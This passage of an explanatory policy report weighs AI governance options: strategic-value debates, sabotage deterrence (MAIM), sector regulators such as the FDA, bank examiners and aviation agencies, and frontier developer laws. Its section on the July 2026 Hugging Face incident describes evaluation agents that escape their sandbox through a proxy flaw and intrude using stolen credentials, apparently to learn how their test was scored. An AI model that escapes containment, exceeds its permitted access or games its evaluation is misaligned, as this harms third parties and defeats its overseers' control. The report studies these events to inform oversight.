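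If Fearon is right, the binary value of nuclear weapons helps keep AI's value continuous, because a country with a survivable arsenal can fall behind in AI without risking conquest. But few countries have such an arsenal, and Fearon accepts that the others could lose territory to whoever first uses AI effectively on the battlefield, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort a country's leaders, although he considers very effective mind control fanciful. His argument also depends on defenders having time to respond. He expects they will, because even brilliant weapon designs have to be funded and manufactured, and soldiers have to be trained to use them.

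### Whether AI research feeds on itself

By September 2026 the leading companies were describing the beginnings of such a recursion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models produced these ratings. *When AI builds itself* (2026) had already reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

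OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

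These are all the companies' own figures, and an independent test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that writing the code for an experiment and reaching a worthwhile conclusion are separate skills, and that AI has advanced further in the first.

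If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, progress should be accelerating. Epoch found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster around April 2024. Automated research is a poor explanation for this, because Anthropic says Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025. Since then the rise has been steady. The best score rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, hardly faster than the trend.

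But a modest effect would not be visible yet. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, and the index would rise by about 20 points a year instead of 15. Over six months, that is a difference of two or three points, too small to notice when each leading model adds several points at once. For research to go ten times as fast, the work that AI could not accelerate would have to fall to a tenth of the total or less. Some of that work may be hard to reduce, since experiments need chips and training runs take time, however quickly an AI can design them.

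The evidence so far therefore fits Horowitz and Kahn's view that AI's strategic value is continuous. It doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, and Anthropic's share of AI-led research, if the ratings are sound, rose very quickly in half a year. A government that waited for the index to start rising faster before acting might also find that a four-month lead had already become a large one.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

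Governments that believe AI's strategic value jumps at some threshold may not wait for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that these governments will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to the threshold. They would fear either that the rival will lose control of its AI, which endangers everybody, or that it will keep control and dominate the rest. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

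A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage training runs, launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading state could not easily protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and its staff could still betray the project. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and to put large data centres far from cities.

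MAIM comes from nuclear deterrence rather than non-proliferation, but it could help an inspectorate. A government would have a reason to admit inspectors even if it got no technology in return, because they could confirm that its data centres were running ordinary services and that rivals had no reason to bomb them.

The threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear test gives a clear signal, but if AI improves slightly every few months, no single improvement may seem worth a war. The leader could then keep advancing without ever provoking a response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but doubts that it could permanently stop progress rather than just slow it. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be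 dangerously unstable.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, obtain the results by espionage and try to make better use of them. Sabotaging the project would undermine that plan. The plan makes sense if AI's value is continuous and a follower can soon catch up, but it would be reckless if Chinese leaders expected the first superintelligence to decide the competition.

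Leaders' beliefs may therefore matter more than which view is correct. Mueller thinks a government could attack a rival's data centres because it wrongly believed the rival was about to become invincible. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

Two other contributors disagree about how to make such mistakes less likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how far the others have got. She therefore thinks fast development that outsiders can follow would be safer than a long, secretive race. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies to skimp on safety and security. Kreps assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like ability across many fields, was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to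 do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, governments would have little time to learn how to judge each other's progress.

### Advantage over rivals and the power to do harm

The debate over whether AI's strategic value is continuous or binary mostly concerns a country's advantage over its rivals, which depends on the difference between their capabilities. That advantage can disappear without any change in the country's own technology, as GPT-4's did when others caught up. The power to do harm depends instead on what a tool can do relative to what its victims can withstand. A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would be just as able to do so ten years later, when nobody would pay to use it for anything else.

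This kind of capability does have a threshold, or at least a range over which its value rises steeply. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the cult as a group with limited expertise that might have done far more harm with good technical help. For such a group, help that falls just short of producing a working weapon may be nearly useless, while slightly better help could be enough. The harm to victims would not depend on whether another country had a more capable model.

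GPT-4 shows only that a model can lose its competitive value. It is harmless because it never reached a threshold of this kind, not because better models came along. No one has shown that later models have reached one in biology either, where the trial with beginners found no clear effect from the models of mid-2025. But if freely available models are good enough for most criminal purposes, as Horowitz and Kahn suggest they may be, they will stay good enough after the frontier has moved on, and the continuous value of AI in competition between states will not reduce the risk of criminal use.

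AI differs from a nuclear bomb partly because defenders can raise the threshold. Once the owners of a program have repaired a flaw, a model's ability to exploit it no longer endangers them. A vaccine could similarly protect people against a particular virus. But *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that power and water systems can go years or even decades without software repairs, because they must run continuously or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A commercially outdated model could still attack these systems.

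The two kinds of value call for different controls. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can tolerate rivals gaining a capability as long as it has something better. One that fears a particular harm needs to keep the capability from every potential attacker, including its own citizens. Being ahead is then useful mainly if it helps to build defences. Selling fewer chips to China might serve the first aim but do little for the second if American companies released the weights of dangerous models for anyone to download.

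Rivals could also agree on the second aim. Fearon considers wider access to weapons of mass destruction more dangerous than any superweapon held by one state. He compares the rivals' shared interest in preventing it to that of Washington and Moscow, which both wanted to keep the bomb from others even as they competed in almost everything else. A threshold of harm would also give negotiators a less arbitrary line than an index score. They would still have to find out where it lies, and testers might learn that a model had crossed it only after people had copied the weights. Fearon expects such controls to be much harder than nuclear ones, because open scientific access to the same biology has enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect.

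## Adapting existing sector regulators

Horowitz and Kahn want governments to regulate AI where people use it, by upgrading regulators that already have legal powers and know the field. Their examples in AI Frontiers range from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing. A sector regulator needs to know what happens if a model gets a particular job wrong, but doesn't need to decide how capable the model is in general or when its strategic value jumps. The same model can face strict rules when it reads X-rays and hardly any when it drafts a hospital's newsletter.

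Horowitz and Kahn's suggested models work quite differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and many medical devices before companies may sell them, and can keep a product off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective for a stated purpose. This burden of proof is the part that would carry over to AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control, and audits how well its 193 member states supervise aviation. Similar standards and audits for AI would give countries a way to decide whether to trust one another's approvals.

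The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a better model for making AI systems work together than for making them safe. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and publishes technical standards that let networks connect. An AI counterpart could set a standard way for AI agents to identify themselves to websites, or a common format for incident reports. Countries mostly follow the ITU's frequency rules because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a country that ignores the rules disrupts its own broadcasts too. A developer that skips a safety test suffers no such immediate penalty.

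The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a treaty rather than a regulator. It sets out what countries may do in which waters and makes each country responsible for the ships that fly its flag. An AI treaty could similarly make each government responsible for the developers on its territory. But shipowners often register their ships in countries with lax supervision, and AI developers might move to such countries too. The United States has never joined the convention, and China rejected a 2016 ruling against it by a tribunal set up under the treaty.

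### A medical device that changes after approval

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI-enabled devices so far have been in the middle risk class. Makers of these devices usually have to show that each one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market in its purpose, technology and test results. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence. The agency can refuse a device that lacks the required evidence and order the recall of one that proves dangerous.

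This system is designed for devices that stay much the same once they are on sale, so a maker often has to apply again before changing one. A developer that wants to retrain AI software every few months may have to apply repeatedly or leave the product unchanged. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised "predetermined change control plans". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe in its original application which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect it expects them to have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again.

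Suppose a program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the maker also wants the program to look for tumours, the maker has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

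In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found 1,614 on the agency's list in September. None of them used generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In March the FDA gave RecovryAI's generative application for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale. The agency's long record with AI therefore comes from programs that do narrow jobs and whose answers testers can usually check.

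In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. People can ask such a device almost anything, its answers vary, and its maker can change the underlying model or its instructions, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains. A conversation can also drift from general information into telling a patient what to do. No change plan could list a test for every question a patient might ask. The maker may also know little about the model if it comes from another company, which RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists among the risks in the paper.

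The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how physicians qualify. A device would first be tested on its knowledge and performance, and the results would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. The agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Exams work for physicians partly because someone who answers the hard questions well rarely fails the easy ones. Language models are less consistent, so their answers to a sample of questions reveal less about how they will answer the rest.

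When a medical device uses another company's model, the FDA suggests a "master file", in which the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a manufacturer of gel capsules that wants to keep its recipe private, although the FDA needs it to assess a drug sold in those capsules. The file would not authorise the model, and the device's maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA would depend on the developer's willingness to share information about the model, even though the model performs most of the device's function.

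The FDA's discussion paper is not yet policy, or even draft guidance, and poses 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (Mondaq) says the approach would "almost certainly require statutory changes".

More fundamentally, the FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. Congress has excluded software for hospital administration and healthy living, and some software that advises doctors who can check its reasoning. A general chatbot is usually outside the agency's authority too if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. As a result, a company that builds a careful diagnostic product on a language model faces review, but the same model can answer a patient's questions through a general chatbot without review.

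### A model that decides on loans

Bank examiners supervise companies rather than products, so they can ask a bank about any AI it uses, including a general chatbot. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. American law also entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal.

The three federal bank regulators revised their advice on statistical models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as checking that a model's design is sound, comparing its predictions with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it. Good practice also includes having the model challenged by experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made.

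Suppose a lending model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default. If borrowers default independently, the actual number would typically differ from 200 by about √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, by chance. If 300 default, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank should adjust or replace the model.

The bank can make this comparison because the model predicts defaults, which the bank can count. If a loan officer instead asks a language model for a recommendation on an application, there may be no predicted default rate to check. Even if there is one, many defaults take a year or more to appear, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. The bank must also tell a rejected applicant the real reasons for the decision, but the reasons a language model writes may not be the ones that determined its answer.

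The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the April guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

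On 4 November the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for its examiners on generative AI and agents (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term the US government adopted in an executive order in October. It tells examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework also recognises that checking a model once may not be enough if its supplier can change it (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026). It creates no new requirements for banks.

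Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. The three federal bank regulators have begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

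Examiners have much less power over the AI company that supplies the model. Under the April guidance, a bank should validate a supplier's product even if the supplier withholds its code, data and methods. A bank can validate a credit score by comparing scores with repayments, but hundreds of banks would each have to test the same general-purpose model from outside, and each would see only its own results.

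### A neural network in an aircraft

Aviation regulators usually ask for more evidence than the FDA or bank examiners do. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the design. For failures that would probably destroy the aircraft, the usual target is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show that a design meets this target, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many. Engineers instead rely on duplicate equipment and on strict rules for building software, which require them to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to test that code thoroughly.

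Part of this method doesn't work for neural networks. If a camera system uses one to find the runway, engineers can't trace the requirement to recognise a runway in rain to any identifiable group of weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting where failures matter least.

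EASA distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team and AI that acts largely on its own. Its detailed guidance of March 2024 covered only the first two, and only models that do not change after approval. Developers would have to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and monitor the system in service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal rules.

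A developer could plausibly meet such demands for the runway finder. The developer can list the kinds of weather, light and runway the system will encounter. A simpler program can compare the system's answer with satellite navigation and switch the system off if the two disagree.

A language model that advises pilots on any problem has no such list of conditions, and no simple program can check every answer it might give. The regulator could limit the model to jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as summarising reports, or refuse to allow it. Refusal is practical in aviation because aircraft can fly without a language model and passengers can't install one.

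### How ICAO's standards gain force

Governments enforce ICAO's standards by controlling access to their own airports and airspace. ICAO itself doesn't approve aircraft, and it has no inspectors with the IAEA's right to visit sites and look for violations. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, a country has to recognise another's certificates for aircraft and crew if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If the rules fall short, it can refuse the certificates, so a government that supervises its airlines badly risks their access to foreign airports.

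Other countries need to know whose supervision is poor, and ICAO's audits help them find out. Since 1999 the organisation has checked whether member states have the necessary laws, trained inspectors and procedures. In 2015 it reported serious shortcomings in Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. The Thai government reorganised its aviation regulator and had its airlines recertified. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025.

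Each government decided for itself, without needing a Security Council vote. The penalty fell on Thai airlines, which gave them a strong reason to press their own government for reform. The arrangement favours countries with large markets, because losing access to American airports costs an airline far more than losing access to a small island's.

Governments could treat AI services the same way, and some researchers propose certifying whole countries' AI regulation for this purpose. Refusal would put real pressure on a company that sells to foreign hospitals and banks. It would do little against open-weight models, or against a government that keeps its best systems for its own use.

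### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Sector regulators mainly deal with products that fail, while much of the case for non-proliferation concerns deliberate misuse of AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should address misuse by investing in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, instead of relying on keeping capabilities from spreading.

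They object that non-proliferation depends on a single choke point, and that adversaries can match the best AI models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to company-hosted ones, and could end up deciding which research people may publish. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the controls would fail and leave society with few other defences.

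Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but the lasting response was to strengthen software, not to restrict computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and delivered fixes faster. Programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

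Proposals for biology include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to misuse AI so that others can close the gaps the experts find. All three measures would help even against an attacker who never used AI.

They also offer a test for when state intervention is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

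- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has already occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations, executive orders or similar powers.

The American order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models had all these features. Officials feared attacks that had not happened, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and acted through a letter without first publishing a rule. FDA review is also precautionary, but Congress authorised it and the burden falls on the company responsible for the device. A treaty to limit training runs would fall between the two, because it would burden developers for what others might do but could go through parliaments. The test therefore doesn't rule out such a treaty. It also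 counts less against controls on developers when the danger comes from their own systems, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because those controls don't burden developers for what others might do.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limits. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that strengthening computer security was a painful process, during which 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. This precedent is less reassuring for biology, because a company can repair its website within days, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent even if a vaccine follows within a year.

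### Whether the regulators are up to it

Resilience requires more of governments than an export ban does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. They suspect this is partly why officials prefer measures that the executive branch can impose on a few companies.

Sector regulators would struggle to recruit and keep the staff needed to oversee AI. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, and AI companies pay specialists far more than any agency can. Regulators may also lack the necessary legal powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2024 the Government Accountability Office advised the FDA to identify the legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress has since ordered the FDA to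 report on whether it can adequately monitor these devices after sale, though some in the field maintain that existing law is enough.

Responsibility is also divided among regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for AI. Two banks that use the same language model for loan decisions could have examiners with different instructions. A fault in that model could also affect hospitals, whose regulators might see a few strange cases without learning that banks had seen them too. Sharing incident reports would help, and agencies could do it without giving up any powers.

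Companies also influence the agencies that supervise them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the FDA's discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce insisted that "device" should not cover software outside the legal definition and warned that a poorly calibrated framework could discourage investment. This is ordinary, public lobbying. Company influence is more dangerous when a regulator relies on the company to do part of the oversight, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX.

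The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction, and it got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of their manual.

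The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A House of Representatives committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging on other safety questions. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

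The Boeing 737 MAX case is a problem for the sectoral approach because the FAA had decades of experience, strong legal powers and a clear safety target. The plane's MCAS flight-control system was also conventional software, which is far easier to understand than a neural network. An agency assessing a general-purpose model would depend even more on what the developer chose to tell it. A new international body would also depend on developers, since its inspectors would need information from the same companies.

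Foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China acted the day after the Ethiopian crash and EASA a day later, while the FAA still considered the aircraft safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March. After Boeing corrected the design, EASA did its own review instead of relying on the FAA's, and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did. Regulators thus used their power to refuse foreign aircraft even against the United States, but only after two highly visible crashes. Wrongly refused loans and missed diagnoses are much harder to notice, so foreign regulators might get no comparable warning that another country's approval of an AI system was unsound.

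## Risks outside any sector, and rules aimed at developers

Sector regulators get involved when a company sells or uses an AI system in their field. Developers train and test models for months before that, and a model can do harm during testing. This is the main objection to Horowitz and Kahn's recommendation to rely on existing regulators. The clearest case so far of harm during testing is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

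### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the test would measure their full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep software away from outside systems.

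The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that relays network traffic, and used it to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's servers with the help of stolen credentials, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

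The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own, and announced this the next day. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

Many newspapers said the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase because the agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter commentary. If they are right, an inspector could have reduced the risk by checking whether the sandbox was secure and whether anyone was watching the network, without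 having to predict what the agents would do.

### Who had authority

No American sector regulator had the job of making those checks, because OpenAI wasn't selling a medical device, making loans or flying aircraft. The American and British institutes that test frontier models do so by agreement with the developers and have no right to inspect how a company runs its own tests. Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that American developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models and what to disclose when something goes wrong.

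Two laws aimed at developers already existed, but neither helped much. The EU's AI Act had imposed duties on companies offering general-purpose models in Europe since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) had been in force since January, but it relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

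While the attack was under way, only Hugging Face's staff could stop it, or OpenAI's if they had noticed it. The police can investigate a break-in, but American hacking law mainly covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's employees meant to attack Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the hacks fell outside the law. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

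A duty to report would have made little difference to the timing, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovery to report an incident, and OpenAI announced its responsibility within about a day. But the public learned of it that quickly because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and another company might not have.

On 16 November LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had filed a lawsuit blaming the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards. The case may make other developers more careful, but the state could bring it only because an attack had already happened, and it began four months afterwards.

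Supporters of resilience could fairly reply that the attack ended because Hugging Face had competent security staff, not because anyone regulated OpenAI. Better defences would also help against agents from a developer in a country with no AI laws. But Hugging Face is a software company that specialises in AI. A water company running software that nobody has patched in ten years might not have noticed the intrusion.

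### Laws for frontier developers

Laws on frontier developers fill some of this gap by placing duties on the company that trains a model, whatever its customers later do with it. Most of these laws cover companies based on how much computing power they use for training.

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties normally starting at 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
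| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Those above the same levels of computing power and revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

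The example model with 100 billion weights, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, falls below all these thresholds. A model twice the size, trained on twice as much text, would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would be subject to the EU's stricter duties but to neither of the American laws.

As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below these limits. The EU law handles this better than the American laws because its threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as dangerous, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less dangerous than presumed.

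Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and take the model off the European market. It could fine a company with $20 billion of annual revenue up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so the duty to manage serious risks can cover testing before release. That would make the AI Act the closest fit to what went wrong in July. But the duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so the Commission would have a weaker claim over an internal model that its developer never intended to sell there.

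New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers had to start registering in November. The state put the office that will supervise them inside its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. A sector regulator can evidently oversee frontier developers too if a legislature gives it the power and staff.

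Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own safety plan, which neither a published plan nor an incident report can show. An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to examine. An audit that only confirmed OpenAI had a committee and a written policy would not have found the flaw in the proxy.

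AI Central argues that none of the remedies proposed since July deals with how developers should build sandboxes, fix weaknesses in their own networks or run dangerous tests. These remedies include a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, OpenAI's plan for national rules, and the promise by Anthropic's chief executive to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This criticism is a good reason to write technical requirements into the standards that auditors use, but it doesn't justify doing without auditors.

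The newsletter also complains that the proposals favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. That worry is fair for the federal proposals, but less so for laws that reserve their main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The harder problem with those laws is that a small company with an efficient training method could build agents as capable as a large company's and avoid most of the duties.

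In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed that law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four more California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, which set up a state framework for independent audits of AI.

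Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws wrote America's first frontier AI laws, but they doubt that legislation can keep up. In September, within months of the first serious test, they asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint voluntary agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders checking compliance. The three described this as an addition to state, federal and international action, not a replacement.

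### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has tried something close to what Horowitz and Kahn recommend. In 2023 its government asked the regulators of data protection, competition, finance, medicines and other fields to use their existing powers to apply five common principles to AI, including safety, fairness and accountability. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill to introduce them.

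A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). With a single regulator, people would not have to work out which agency handles their complaint, and the regulator could notice when one faulty model was causing trouble in both banks and hospitals. But it would have to hire experts in medicine and finance or borrow them from other agencies. It would also have no more power than the present regulators over a model still in the laboratory, unless Parliament gave it a right to inspect developers.

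Britain's AI Security Institute can test closed models only if their developers cooperate. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about this in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI endangered national security but said it might also help protect it. He pointed out that he had given the AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

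A law could oblige Anthropic to hand over a model, which a more senior minister cannot do. The government may fear that a compulsory test would lead American companies to release their models in Britain late or not at all. As Burnham took office in July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to have trouble balancing his domestic priorities against a tenser international situation.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

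A British or Californian law can't do much about a developer elsewhere. Robert Trager, one of the scholars behind the Oxford comparison of NPT+ with stronger regimes, proposed a way round this with several colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their plan borrows from three bodies that judge how well governments supervise an industry: the International Civil Aviation Organization, its counterpart for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It would work in four steps:

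1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing the development and use of civilian AI.
2. A new International AI Organization examines each country's laws and how well officials enforce them. It certifies the country, not its companies or their models.
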